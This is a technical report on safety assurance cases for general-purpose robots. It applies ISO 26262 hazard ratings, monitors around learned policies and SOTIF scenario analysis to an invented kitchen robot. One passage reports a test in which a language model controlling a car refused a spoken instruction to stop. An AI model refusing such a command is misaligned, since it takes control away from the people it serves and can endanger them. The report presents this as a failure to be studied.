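# Safety assurance cases for general-purpose robots: grading deployment claims when the task set is open

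## Assurance cases, operating domains and general-purpose robots

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptable for a stated use. A safety case is an assurance case about safety, and regulators in several industries require one. In Great Britain, gas transporters may not convey gas until the Health and Safety Executive has accepted their safety case, and in Australia, offshore petroleum facilities need a case in force at each stage from construction to decommissioning (Safety-Critical Systems Club, *Assurance Case Guidance*, 2021). ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, also requires a safety case, and UL 4600, a standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous machines, specifies topics that a safety case must address.

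Robot makers are now building machines that accept instructions in ordinary language and attempt tasks nobody listed in advance. The car industry's methods are a natural starting point for arguing that such a machine is safe enough, but they require a written description of what the machine does and where, and these robots lack the description of what they do.

### The parts of an assurance case

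SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assurance case as "a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system will work as intended for a defined application in a defined environment. The case starts with a top-level claim, for example that a robot will not injure the people around it. This claim is too broad to test, so the author divides it into sub-claims repeatedly until a test report or an analysis can support each one directly. The argument is the reasoning for why the sub-claims, taken together, are enough to support the claim above them. Context defines the scope within which the claim holds, and assumptions are statements that the author relies on without proving.

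Safety engineers who draw such arguments usually use goal structuring notation (GSN), a graphical notation developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. A rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A circle holds a reference to evidence, called a solution. A box with rounded ends holds context. A solid-headed arrow runs from a goal to whatever supports it, and a hollow-headed arrow runs from a goal to its context.

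A small example is the warehouse robot in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), a real type of machine that carries stock between storage and picking stations while people work around it. Negri, who leads a robotics safety centre at Amazon Robotics, presented the work at an MIT workshop in March 2026. The proposed framework is still in development, so its performance figures are targets. The timing figures and test method below are Negri's, but the argument is an illustration.

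| Box | Shape | Text | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1, goal | Rectangle | The robot does not run into people while it carries stock in Warehouse A | Top of the diagram |
| C1, context | Rounded box | Operating conditions in Warehouse A | Hollow head, from G1 |
| G2, goal | Rectangle | The robot issues a stop command within 100 milliseconds of detecting a person inside its braking distance (95% of cases; never above 150) | Solid head, from G1 |
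| Sn1, solution | Circle | Hardware-in-the-loop test results for the stop command | Solid head, from G2 |

The arrow from G1 to G2 represents the claim that G2, if true, is enough to establish G1. G2 is not enough here. In one of Negri's accident scenarios, a second robot driving past blocks the first robot's laser scanner for 67 milliseconds, and a worker steps into the blind spot. The first robot never detects the worker, so G2 remains true while G1 fails. The argument also needs a sub-goal about detection, for which Negri's target is hazard detection coverage of at least 98% over 50,000 scenarios. If coverage means the share of scenarios in which the robot detects the hazard, that target would still allow up to 1,000 misses, and the argument would have to include a justification for tolerating them.

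GSN is mainly useful for helping a reader find the step in an argument to challenge. As SCSC points out, drawing an argument in GSN does not show that it is true. Fuller diagrams add a parallelogram for the strategy that connects a goal to its sub-goals, and ovals for assumptions and justifications. The assumptions deserve the closest reading, because an assumption attached to a goal applies to the whole argument beneath it. If G1 assumes a dry floor, none of the braking tests below it support G1 on a wet floor, however well the engineers ran them.

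### Writing down where a machine works

The context box C1 refers to a long document, which for automated vehicles describes the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which an automated system is meant to work. BSI's glossary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its wording from the driving-automation standard SAE J3016. Its definition includes restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular road features.

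The ODD for Negri's warehouse robot fits in a short table. The robot works indoors, in a warehouse with a structured layout, at up to 2.0 metres per second. It carries a laser scanner (LiDAR) that sweeps the full circle 30 times a second with a nominal range of 25 metres, and a forward-facing camera that records colour and depth at 30 frames a second. Lighting ranges from 1,000 to 10,000 lux. People are always present, whether pickers, maintenance staff or supervisors. At most 40 robots share a zone, and the safety functions do not depend on a cloud connection.

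Even a domain this well defined can omit a condition that matters. Its lighting entry limits brightness but not colour. In one of Negri's scenarios, the lamps drift from a colour temperature of 4,000 to 5,500 kelvin, and the accuracy of the perception software falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months without triggering an alarm. The warehouse could stay within its brightness limits throughout. Once someone notices the omission, it is easy to add a line for colour temperature. One company controls the lamps, the floor plan and the job, so it can both write the line and enforce it.

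Enforcement is weaker outside a warehouse. BSI (2023) therefore distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions in which the operator deploys the system, which may include some that the ODD excludes. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) also allow for departures from the intended domain in *The Safety of Autonomy*, a University of York proposal for assuring autonomous systems of every kind. They consider it unrealistic to suppose that a system never leaves its domain, and they require a separate argument about what happens when it does. They also argue for tying every safety case to a setting, because a humanoid that assists residents in a retirement home presents different hazards from one in a factory, even if the two are physically identical.

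### Faults, and functions that were never good enough

Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 26262 adapts a general industrial standard, IEC 61508, to road vehicles. Under ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), engineers begin with an item definition, a description of the system under study. They then analyse its hazards, rate each one on a scale that the next section applies to a kitchen, and derive a safety concept from the result. The standard addresses random hardware failures, such as a dead sensor, and systematic failures, such as a software bug. It does not cover nominal performance, which is how well the system does its job when nothing has broken.

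ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency may lie in the specification, when it omits what the system should do in some situation, or in performance, when the system cannot perceive or decide well enough. Certain circumstances, which ISO calls triggering conditions, turn the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. ISO singles out functions that use machine learning as subject to these concerns. It includes reasonably foreseeable misuse by the user but excludes cyberattacks and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

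ISO wrote the 26262 series on the assumption that the intended function is safe, so engineers using it need to control departures from that function. The SOTIF standard assumes those faults have been dealt with and covers the safety of the function itself. Neither standard applies to warehouse robots, but Negri's scenarios divide along the same line. A laser scanner whose signal-to-noise ratio decays from 35 to 18 decibels is a hardware problem, which functional safety methods are suited to handle. If the perception software misses workers in yellow vests because its training data poorly represented people dressed that way, that is a SOTIF problem, since every component is working as built. Replacing the scanner would fix the first problem but not the second. ISO concedes that insufficiencies like the second could also be classified as systematic faults, but it keeps them separate because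 the remedies differ.

### From an instruction to a movement

Unlike most robots, a general-purpose robot takes free-form instructions and attempts tasks its makers did not list in advance. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in this field, reserves the term "embodied AI" for agents whose learned intelligence operates in a closed loop with an environment. It distinguishes embodied AI from robotics in general, which includes fixed, preprogrammed and remotely operated machines.

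Robots that accept free-form instructions usually rely on a vision-language-action model (VLA). Developers take a vision-language model, which has learned from web data to relate images to text, and train it further to output robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write the result as a policy π(A | I, ℓ, q). I is the current camera images, ℓ is the instruction, q is the state of the robot's body, such as its joint angles, and A is a chunk of future actions, such as the next several positions of the arm and gripper. The model produces a chunk, the robot executes some or all of it, and the cycle repeats with new camera images.

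The chunks are needed because many of these models compute only a few times a second, while the robot needs commands tens of times a second. For example, if a model computes three times a second and the robot needs thirty commands a second, each chunk has to contain at least ten actions. The arm may then be acting on an image a third of a second old. In that time, an arm moving at, say, half a metre per second covers about 17 centimetres, and a child's hand can enter its path.

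Some VLAs use a single network to map images and words directly to actions. Others join a slow vision-language model to a fast action module and train the two together. In hierarchical designs, a high-level model writes an explicit intermediate step, often a subtask in plain words, and a separately trained controller carries it out. A person or a program could at least read that step before the arm moves. Kadam and Parsa note that most VLAs observe only the present moment. A robot that lights a burner and then turns to the sink may therefore have no input indicating that the burner is on.

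None of this restricts the instruction ℓ. Unless the makers add a filter, the robot will move in some way in response to any sentence, and whether the movement is sensible depends on how well its training generalizes. Results so far are mixed. Kadam and Parsa describe commercial models that clean homes absent from their training data, but they also review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

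From here on, this report uses an invented example, the kitchen robot, to represent general-purpose robots. It is a one-armed, wheeled home robot that takes spoken instructions, and a VLA controls it. Any figures given for it are illustrative.

### One task in many places, many tasks in one kitchen

A driverless car performs one task, driving, in many places, and its operational design domain (ODD) limits those places. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) describes the ODD as unlimited at level 5, the top level of driving automation, but the task is still limited to driving.

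The kitchen robot stays in one room, but its hazards change with each instruction. "Slice the bread" involves a knife. "Warm the soup" involves a hot burner, scalding liquid and a pan that may boil dry. "Bring Grandad his tablets" involves no dangerous tool, but bringing the wrong box could do the most harm of the three. An ODD table of the kind Negri drew up, with floor area, lighting and top speed, would be the same for all three tasks.

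The difference becomes sharper in symbols. Let p(t) be the share of instructions that ask for task t, and h(t) the expected harm each time the robot attempts it, averaged over the conditions it meets. The expected harm per instruction is

R = Σ p(t) × h(t), summed over all tasks t.

The sum has one term for the car, and every further mile adds evidence about it. Nobody can list the terms for the kitchen robot, and the weights p(t) are unknown, because users choose its tasks after the sale. A low h for one task is also weak evidence about another. For example, a thousand uneventful dishwasher loads barely change the estimated risk of the tablet errand.

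A longer task list is of limited help because it is still a fixed list. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry to the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated household work. A single learned policy handles most of the hundred tasks, and the entrants route 14 of them to an agent built on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's large language model. This is a broad repertoire, but the organisers fixed it in advance, so an assessor could go through it one task at a time. A maker could also fix a list for the kitchen robot and have it refuse everything else, and the existing methods would apply with fairly modest changes. That is a serious option, but the robot would lose the open-endedness that distinguishes it from an appliance.

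Spoken instructions are also incomplete. McDermid and colleagues observe that autonomous systems pursue objectives that people can define only partially or implicitly, and that humans fill in the rest. For example, someone asked to clear the table knows to put out the candle first without being told. Feng and colleagues conclude that an instruction with no harmful words in it can still lead to a hazardous action. Misuse is also harder to define for a general-purpose robot. ISO can exclude acts that clearly violate a car's intended use, but when a robot's intended use is to do as the user asks, it is much less clear which requests fall outside it.

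According to Negri, the classical machinery standards assume that designers fully specify behaviour in advance, can enumerate the faults, and validate the system once. Negri argues that none of these assumptions holds for robots that run on machine learning at the scale of a million machines or more. The kitchen robot also lacks the fixed job that the warehouse robot has.

### Why grade the claims

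A deployment claim is a statement that a given robot configuration may do given tasks under given conditions at an acceptable risk. The definition specifies a configuration because a robot's controller can change with the task. The BEHAVIOR entry, for example, uses two controllers, and evidence about one is not evidence about the other. A graded claim is a deployment claim placed on an ordered scale, where a higher grade permits more and requires stronger support.

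Suppose the kitchen robot has wiped worktops for months under supervision without hurting anyone, has carried hot pans a few dozen times, and has never fetched medicine. If a regulator must approve or reject the whole machine, approval would cover fetching medicine, for which there is no evidence, while rejection would disregard everything the maker has learned about worktops. A single verdict is also hard to revise when something goes wrong. SCSC advises authors who find counter-evidence to amend the argument, or to modify the claim to reflect the new uncertainty. If the robot spills boiling water, an assessor who has graded its tasks separately can withdraw permission for hot liquids and still let it wipe worktops. With only one verdict for the whole machine, the assessor has to recall the robot or explain the spill away, and a maker with robots left to sell will want the spill explained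 away.

Grades also raise problems that the T0 to T5 proposal, discussed near the end, will have to address. An ordered scale assumes that tasks can be ranked, but it is not obvious whether carrying a knife across an empty room should rank above or below handing a grape to a toddler. A person or system must also decide which grade an instruction requires before the robot moves, and an instruction like "Make me some lunch" could mean making a sandwich or cooking with a pan of hot oil.

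## Rating the hazards of a kitchen robot under ISO 26262

No maker of household robots has to follow ISO 26262, but its hazard analysis is worth trying on the kitchen robot. Engineers start with a description of the machine and derive a graded safety requirement in a few explicit steps, so it is fairly easy to see which steps an open task set makes difficult.

### From the item to a safety goal

Engineers start with the item definition. According to *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018), it must describe the item's functional concept, system boundaries, operating environment, legal requirements and dependencies on other items. It sets out what the item does, and engineers choose the hardware and software later.

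The engineers derive a list of malfunctions from this definition. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, names brainstorming, failure mode analysis and field studies as typical techniques. A gripper's malfunctions are opening unintentionally, failing to open, closing unintentionally and squeezing too hard.

A malfunction does harm only in some situations, so the engineers pair each malfunction with the situations where the item operates. ISO 26262 calls a harmful pairing a hazardous event. The situations include foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, according to *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020). The paper also reports a complaint that the standard gives little guidance on finding hazards systematically. The engineers then give each hazardous event three ratings.

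| Rating | Question | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (S) | How bad could the injury be? | S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal) |
| Exposure (E) | How often is the item in a situation where this malfunction could do harm? | E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently) |
| Controllability (C) | Can the people involved avoid the harm in time? | C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control) |

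Exposure measures how common the situation is, not how likely the fault is. The standard defines controllability more broadly than the usual description, which is an average driver's ability to avert the harm. Its definition, quoted in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), refers to "the timely reactions of the persons involved", who can include a bystander in a kitchen.

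A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how rigorously the engineers must meet the resulting requirement. As a shortcut, Schildbach adds the three numbers. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the strictest level. If the sum is lower or any rating is zero, the event needs no ASIL and ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

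For every event with an ASIL, the engineers set a safety goal, such as "the gripper must not open unintentionally while it holds hot liquid". The goal has the event's ASIL, and each technical requirement inherits the highest ASIL among the goals it serves. The engineers rate the item without its internal safety mechanisms (*Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development*, 2020), so a maker cannot lower a rating by pointing to a monitor it plans to add.

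Companies rarely publish these analyses. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) is one exception. It covers a driverless truck that shields roadworks crews on German motorways. The truck keeps to the hard shoulder and to the lanes where traffic joins or leaves, at no more than 12 kilometres an hour. The team set 17 safety goals. Detecting obstacles needed no ASIL, because people could generally get out of the way of such a slow vehicle. Preventing the truck from crossing the hard-shoulder marking was first rated ASIL D. The team then added a limit on the steering angle, so that any drift into traffic would be slow enough for other drivers to react. The steering limit was rated ASIL D instead, and the original goal dropped to ASIL B.

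Even this narrow job took several rounds of analysis. The project team had planned to let the truck drive around obstacles in the right-hand lane, but dropped the feature because it was too challenging for their resources. The severity and controllability ratings were based purely on expert judgement. Stolte and colleagues concluded that conventional hazard analysis is of limited use for automated vehicles with a wider range of functions, and a kitchen robot has an even wider range.

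### One gripper, two loads

Suppose an electrical fault opens the kitchen robot's gripper. In the first situation, the robot is carrying an empty plastic cup near an adult. The worst outcome is a light injury (S1), the robot carries cups all the time (E4), and almost any adult can avoid a falling cup (C1). The three ratings add up to 6, so the event needs no ASIL.

In the second situation, the robot carries boiling water past a toddler. A scald can kill a small child (S3), and a toddler can't be expected to get out of the way (C3). Severity and controllability add up to 6, so the level depends only on exposure. The frequencies below adapt the standard's guidance for drivers, and the households are invented.

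| Robot carries boiling water past a toddler | Example household | Exposure | Sum | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than once a year | Couple whose grandchild lives abroad | E1 | 7 | A |
| A few times a year | Couple whose grandchild visits at holidays | E2 | 8 | B |
| Once a month or more | Family that asks for tea on some weekends | E3 | 9 | C |
| Almost every time it works | Family that asks for tea all day | E4 | 10 | D |

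The robot is the same in all four rows, and the kitchen could be too. Only the people and their requests differ, yet the ratings range from the lightest level to the strictest. The unknown weights p(t) from the previous section, the shares of instructions that ask for each task, appear here as exposure ratings.

Carmakers can largely avoid this difficulty because all drivers use cars for the same job. Schildbach notes that engineers can take exposure values for many driving situations from standard tables, such as those of the German Association of the Automotive Industry. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) gives a rating method and example results, but only for collisions involving a vehicle's motion control systems. A robot maker could survey its customers and build a similar table for kitchens, but the table would describe what people asked for in the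 survey year. If a couple then had a child, they could move from the first row to the last without anyone revisiting the analysis.

Engineers can recognise a malfunction only if they know the intended function. The kitchen robot's gripper should open in mid-air when a user asks it to drop a ball for the dog, but the same movement is a dangerous fault when the robot is holding a kettle. An item definition that reads "does what the user asks" gives engineers no way to tell these cases apart in advance.

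Schildbach raises a milder version of this objection for automated vehicles, whose requirements "may even become infinite" as roads, weather and other drivers vary. He mentions restricting the vehicle to specific, well-defined environments as one remedy, but this does not help with a robot that already works in a single room.

### Rating for the worst case

The simplest fix is to assume the most dangerous load, the most helpless bystander and the highest exposure for every malfunction. Because the scale stops at D, the rating then no longer depends on the household, so an unintended gripper opening is ASIL D in every home. The list of malfunctions is also finite if engineers define them by the robot's body, which has one arm, one gripper and a set of wheels. A maker can therefore commit to the integrity of the body before anyone knows what the robot will do with it. This is probably the part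 of ISO 26262 that carries over best.

ASIL D sets a stricter target for hardware failures than the lower levels do. Schildbach gives the target as 10 failures per billion hours for ASIL D and 100 for ASIL B and C. If 100,000 kitchen robots each ran for 1,000 hours a year, the fleet would accumulate 100 million hours, which would allow one such failure a year under ASIL D and ten under ASIL B or C. Schildbach treats these figures as goals for the development process, and finished systems usually fail far less often.

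The worst-case rating places much stricter demands on the software because every component that can open the gripper inherits ASIL D, including the vision-language-action model that decides when to let go. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) show how far learned models are from such targets, using the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508, the industrial standard on which ISO 26262 is based. SIL 4, the strictest level, allows a safety function to fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. Models for common classification tasks generally make a mistake between once in 10 and once in 1,000 attempts. The comparison is rough because the standard applies its numerical targets to random hardware faults and not to software. Still, if the kitchen robot misjudged one carry in 1,000 and a family asked for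 tea three times a day, that home would see about one misjudgement a year, though most misjudgements would spill nothing.

The maker could reduce the severity instead, as the roadworks team did by keeping its truck slow. Slowing the arm would do little to protect the toddler, because spilled boiling water scalds however slowly the arm moves. Barring the robot from carrying anything above 50°C would help, but it could then no longer make tea. Adler and Klaes describe the same trade-off for collaborative robots in factories, where limits on a gripper's speed and force reduce both risk and performance. Designing for the worst case also restricts tasks that don't need the limits, such as carrying the plastic cup.

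Worst-case rating also leaves out hazards that involve no malfunction of the robot's body. For example, the robot could bring someone the wrong tablets even though its gripper opened and closed as commanded.

### A platform built for assumed uses

Car suppliers have long had to develop parts without knowing which vehicle will contain them. ISO 26262 lets them treat such a part as a safety element out of context. The supplier assumes certain uses and requirements, records them, and develops the part to meet them. The carmaker later checks that these assumptions hold in the vehicle. Schildbach's example is an electronic control unit whose safety manual gives a rate of 3 failures per billion hours. An ASIL D target of 10 failures per billion hours then leaves 7 for the remaining hardware.

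A company could sell a robot body on these terms. The manual for the kitchen robot's base, arm and gripper might list the assumptions that loads don't exceed one kilogram, no liquid is above 50°C and no child is within a metre. Other companies could then add their own learned policies and reuse the evidence about the body, provided they kept to those assumptions.

The weak point is that nobody would check these assumptions in a kitchen. In the car industry, an engineer checks them before the vehicle goes on sale, but a kitchen robot's user puts the platform into a new context with every instruction and won't look in the manual first. For example, "Take the soup to the table" may break the temperature assumption. The robot would have to run the check itself each time, which is the purpose of the instruction checks in a later section.

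Even a diligent user could not guarantee some of the assumptions. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat, which assumes that the heat shows through their clothes. A factory can restrict what its workers wear, but nobody enforces a dress code in a home, and a toddler in a padded snowsuit would break the assumption. Adler and Klaes propose modular assurance cases, in which one component's assumption becomes a claim that another component has to guarantee. For the kitchen robot, this would at least expose the gap, because no component would guarantee the assumption "no child within a metre".

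### A small monitor around a learned policy

A third option is to split the design so that meeting the safety requirement no longer depends on the part nobody can verify. ISO 26262 permits this and calls it ASIL decomposition. If two elements can each satisfy a requirement on their own and are sufficiently independent, engineers may assign them lower ASILs than the original requirement had. At the extreme, one element keeps the full ASIL D and the other needs no ASIL, so the rating could apply to a small programmed monitor and not to the learned policy.

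Independence is hard to achieve in software. Schildbach cites research showing that separate teams writing the same program were likely to make the same errors. For similar reasons, it is doubtful that two policies trained on the same web data would fail independently, so the monitor should work on a different principle from the policy.

It also has to keep working when the policy fails. When several programs share a control unit, all of them must meet the highest ASIL among them unless the engineers can show freedom from interference. According to Schildbach, this requires memory protection to stop one program from overwriting another's data, a watchdog to preserve the order and timing of tasks, and end-to-end protection to secure messages between control units.

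To decide what the monitor should enforce, engineers can use the safety envelope, a pattern that Salay and Czarnecki (2018) describe in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. It works if engineers can strengthen a safety requirement until they can specify it completely. For example, nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like, but "detect all obstacles within 10 metres" is a stricter requirement that covers pedestrians too, and a conventional program can meet it with suitable sensors.

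The kitchen robot could have an envelope of this kind. A force sensor in its wrist measures the weight hanging from the gripper, and the monitor blocks any command to open the gripper while that weight exceeds, say, 100 grams. Once the kettle rests on the worktop, the reading falls and the gripper may open. The rule needs no camera or understanding of the task, so it works equally well for tasks nobody foresaw. It would also stop the robot from dropping a heavy ball for the dog, but that restriction seems acceptable.

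If the gripper closes on a child's hand and the child pulls, the wrist sensor registers a load and the monitor keeps the gripper shut. The malfunction "fails to open" therefore needs its own safety goal, which conflicts in this case with the goal of keeping hold of a load. To meet both goals, the monitor would have to distinguish a hand from a handle, and the engineers were trying to keep that sort of perception out of it. A weaker grip would reduce the injury but might not hold a full kettle.

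Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) state in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that, in general, the monitor must be able to intervene in every failure mode of the complex component, or that component keeps some of the safety requirements. Their example is a learned model that estimates the charge in a car battery. A simple monitor checks voltage and temperature and can block the estimate before the battery overheats. This handles the most critical consequence, but the learned model must still handle some sensor faults, so it needs its own evidence.

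The wrist monitor does not meet the condition either. The robot may set a mug of boiling water down at the edge of a low table, within a toddler's reach. The weight comes off the wrist and the gripper opens as it should, so no rule is broken. The remaining danger comes from where the policy chose to put the mug.

Halos for Robotics, a safety platform from the chip maker NVIDIA, is a commercial version of the split design. The details here come from NVIDIA's own account. The robot computer has a "safety island", a section of the chip with its own power, clocks and connections, physically isolated from the processors that run AI software. NVIDIA rates the island as capable of SIL 3. One software configuration also places AI programs and safety-critical functions in separate virtual machines, and the hardware adds memory controls, watchdogs and internal firewalls. These features closely match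 Schildbach's list for freedom from interference.

NVIDIA's worked example is a forklift that loads trailers. Its onboard safety system tends to mistake cargo and trailer walls for obstacles, so the forklift slows to a crawl or stops. Cameras around the loading area feed a learned perception system, which reports events such as a person entering the area. A simple state machine on the safety island uses these reports to mute the onboard safety system when the forklift is inside the trailer and the area is clear, and to switch it back on when a worker steps in. Another program checks for blocked cameras, poor lighting and images unlike the training data, and triggers a return to onboard safety if it detects any of them.

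The state machine is small enough to verify, but its decisions depend on the perception system's output. If the perception system misses a worker in a clear, ordinary image, the state machine follows its rules correctly and still leaves the onboard protection muted. By Skoglund and colleagues' condition, the perception system still carries safety requirements. NVIDIA reports that the certification company TÜV Rheinland inspected the safety concept, but gives no error rate for detecting people. It offers the application note on using the platform for safety only under a non-disclosure agreement. UL's *Applying Automotive AI Safety Lessons to Robotics and Automation* also presents Halos as proof that automotive safety methods extend to robots, though UL sells assessments to companies preparing for NVIDIA's inspections.

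Halos provides a better place to run a monitor. A monitor running there could keep enforcing the kitchen robot's wrist rule if the learned policy crashed, but Halos would not supply a rule about where to put the mug.

### Software methods and ISO/PAS 8800

A monitor leaves some of the burden on the learned policy, so the maker also needs evidence about the policy itself. ISO 26262 sets few numerical targets for software. Part 6 relies instead on the principle that careful specification, coding, review and testing reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Salay and Czarnecki examined which of its 83 software methods suit machine learning.

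Some of the methods that ISO 26262 recommends, such as naming conventions and limits on the use of pointers, are clearly meant for human programmers. A more serious problem is that the methods assume a complete specification and a program that an engineer can read, and a vision-language-action model meets neither condition. Salay and Czarnecki weighted the methods by how strongly the standard recommends them and removed each condition in turn. Without a specification, about half of both the verification and the testing methods still apply. With a specification but an unreadable model, nearly all the testing methods still apply, but only about a quarter of the verification methods do.

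Test failures also make the standard hard to apply to learned models. A programmer can fix every error that appears on a known input, so the standard treats each failed software test as serious at every ASIL. Learned models usually fail some of their tests even when they are good enough to ship. Salay and Czarnecki propose, among other things, explicit requirements for the training data and partial specifications, which are rules that every output must obey but that don't fully determine the output. The wrist rule would qualify as a partial specification. However, they assume that learning is confined to individual components within a conventional design. They exclude systems that learn the whole path from sensors to actuators, as some models that could drive the kitchen robot do.

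The standard offers an alternative to its development process, the proven-in-use argument, which relies on a component's record in the field. Schildbach puts the permitted rate for ASIL D at one incident per billion hours. The imaginary fleet of 100,000 robots would need ten years to accumulate that many hours, and a maker would be unlikely to leave the robots' policy unchanged for that long.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), fills part of the gap. It applies to AI in series-production road vehicles, so a robot maker could only borrow from it. Skoglund and colleagues explain that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI model and the AI system around it, while ISO 26262 still covers the complete item and its conventional parts. ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, also applies to functions that depend on complex sensors, such as cameras.

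The new document shifts much of the attention from code to data. One long clause covers the life cycle of datasets, from requirements and design to maintenance. Other clauses cover assurance arguments, testing, safety analysis and operation in the field. Engineers define the range of inputs the model should handle, then derive safety requirements from that range and from the functions and safety duties assigned to the AI system. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) adds that insufficiencies found during operation also feed into those requirements. ISO also calls for re-evaluating the assurance argument periodically and covers how to retrain and re-approve a model already in use. These provisions suit a robot whose tasks change after sale much better than a single rating at the start does.

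*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle down into measurable targets for the AI component, such as error rates. It says this assumption fails even for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. The kitchen robot lacks such targets too, because setting them would require knowing how often each task occurs and how dangerous it is, the same unknowns that made the exposure rating uncertain.

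Dataset requirements are also hard to apply to a model that someone else trained. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for large language models in cars. A carmaker that buys a general-purpose model controls neither its training data nor its training, so it cannot trace either as safety engineers expect. A robot maker that builds on a ready-made vision-language model faces much the same problem.

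Feakins and colleagues also ran 30 spoken driving commands through Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which a language model turns speech into vehicle commands. They tried four models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded. Some responses took under a tenth of a second and others took many seconds, which is too long for steering. One model refused an instruction to stop. The test shows that such failures occur, but it was not designed to measure how often. Such a refusal falls under what ISO/PAS 8800 calls value alignment, which means that a system's behaviour agrees with human values and with what people expect it to do. Feakins and colleagues find only a few short sections on the subject in ISO/PAS 8800, and they judge the available remedies, such as written instructions to the model, incomplete for safety-critical use. ISO marked the document for revision in February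 2026.

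## Searching for unknown hazards under the SOTIF standard

A kitchen robot can bring someone the wrong tablets or put boiling water within a toddler's reach even when every part works as intended. ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, addresses this kind of harm in cars. Engineers who follow it look for circumstances in which a machine that works as intended can still cause harm. They also have to argue that the circumstances they haven't found carry little risk. That argument is much harder to make when users choose the tasks.

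### Four areas of scenarios

ISO (2022) defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes, together with the actions and events that connect them and the machine's goals. The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether anyone has identified them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. In the examples below, a user asks the kitchen robot to wipe the hob.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
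| Known | Area 1: the hob is cold and empty | Area 2: a ring is still hot |
| Unknown | Area 4: an unfamiliar hob that the robot would wipe safely | Area 3: a danger nobody has thought of or met |

The aim is to shrink area 2, the known hazardous scenarios, and area 3, the unknown ones. Engineers shrink area 2 by changing the design until a scenario no longer causes hazardous behaviour. To shrink area 3, they have to discover the scenarios in it, which moves them into area 2, where engineers can change the design to address them.

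*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the areas represent the number of scenarios, not the risk they pose. A team could eliminate fifty scenarios in which the robot smears grease on a worktop and leave the one in which it scalds a child. The paper also explains that engineers can evaluate the risk of known scenarios directly but need statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough.

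ISO describes harm as the result of a chain of events. A triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency, the machine behaves hazardously, and someone gets hurt if they are in the way and nobody regains control in time. In ISO's example, a car on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The insufficiency is the inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever made this sign look like a vehicle. Engineers can improve the perception, though they can't remove the signs from the road.

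### "Wipe the hob"

The procedure starts with a specification of the function, which for this task might require the robot to clear loose objects from the hob, wipe the surface with a damp cloth and put the cloth away. A specification that omits the temperature of the rings is already insufficient in ISO's sense. The engineers then identify hazards and set an acceptance criterion, the level of risk they will tolerate. ISO excludes heat, fire and toxicity unless the intended function directly causes them. The analysis would therefore cover a cloth that the robot presses onto a hot ring, but not an overheating battery.

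Next, the engineers look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), which applies the standard to software that plans a car's path, lists some of the methods ISO suggests, including analysing the requirements, the operational design domain (ODD), the dependencies between functions, and field experience. For the hob, engineers using such methods might find these three.

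| Source | Triggering condition | Insufficiency | Hazardous behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | A glass lid lies on the hob | The depth camera sees through the glass | The arm sweeps the lid to the floor, where it shatters |
| Scene | A ring is still hot but no longer glows | The robot has no temperature sensor, and its specification does not require one | The robot presses a synthetic cloth onto the ring, and the cloth melts |
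| Instruction | Someone puts a pan of hot oil on the hob after the user asks the robot to wipe it | The robot checks the request only on hearing it | The robot pushes the pan aside to clean underneath |

The glass lid is the most familiar of these to a car engineer because it resembles the road sign case. More training images of glass might help with the lid, but they would not help with the hot ring if it looks the same as a cold one.

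Khalastchi (2026), in *When "No Worries" Went Wrong*, reports a real case like the hot ring. A research consortium's office robot, sent to fetch coffee, drove down a corridor that a cleaner had just mopped and left tracks. It had no detector for wet floors. To avoid building a detector for every such situation, the team considered having a vision-language model judge whether a route was appropriate at that moment, but did not implement this. The same approach would be sensible for the kitchen robot, though the model could not judge a temperature unless a sensor measured it.

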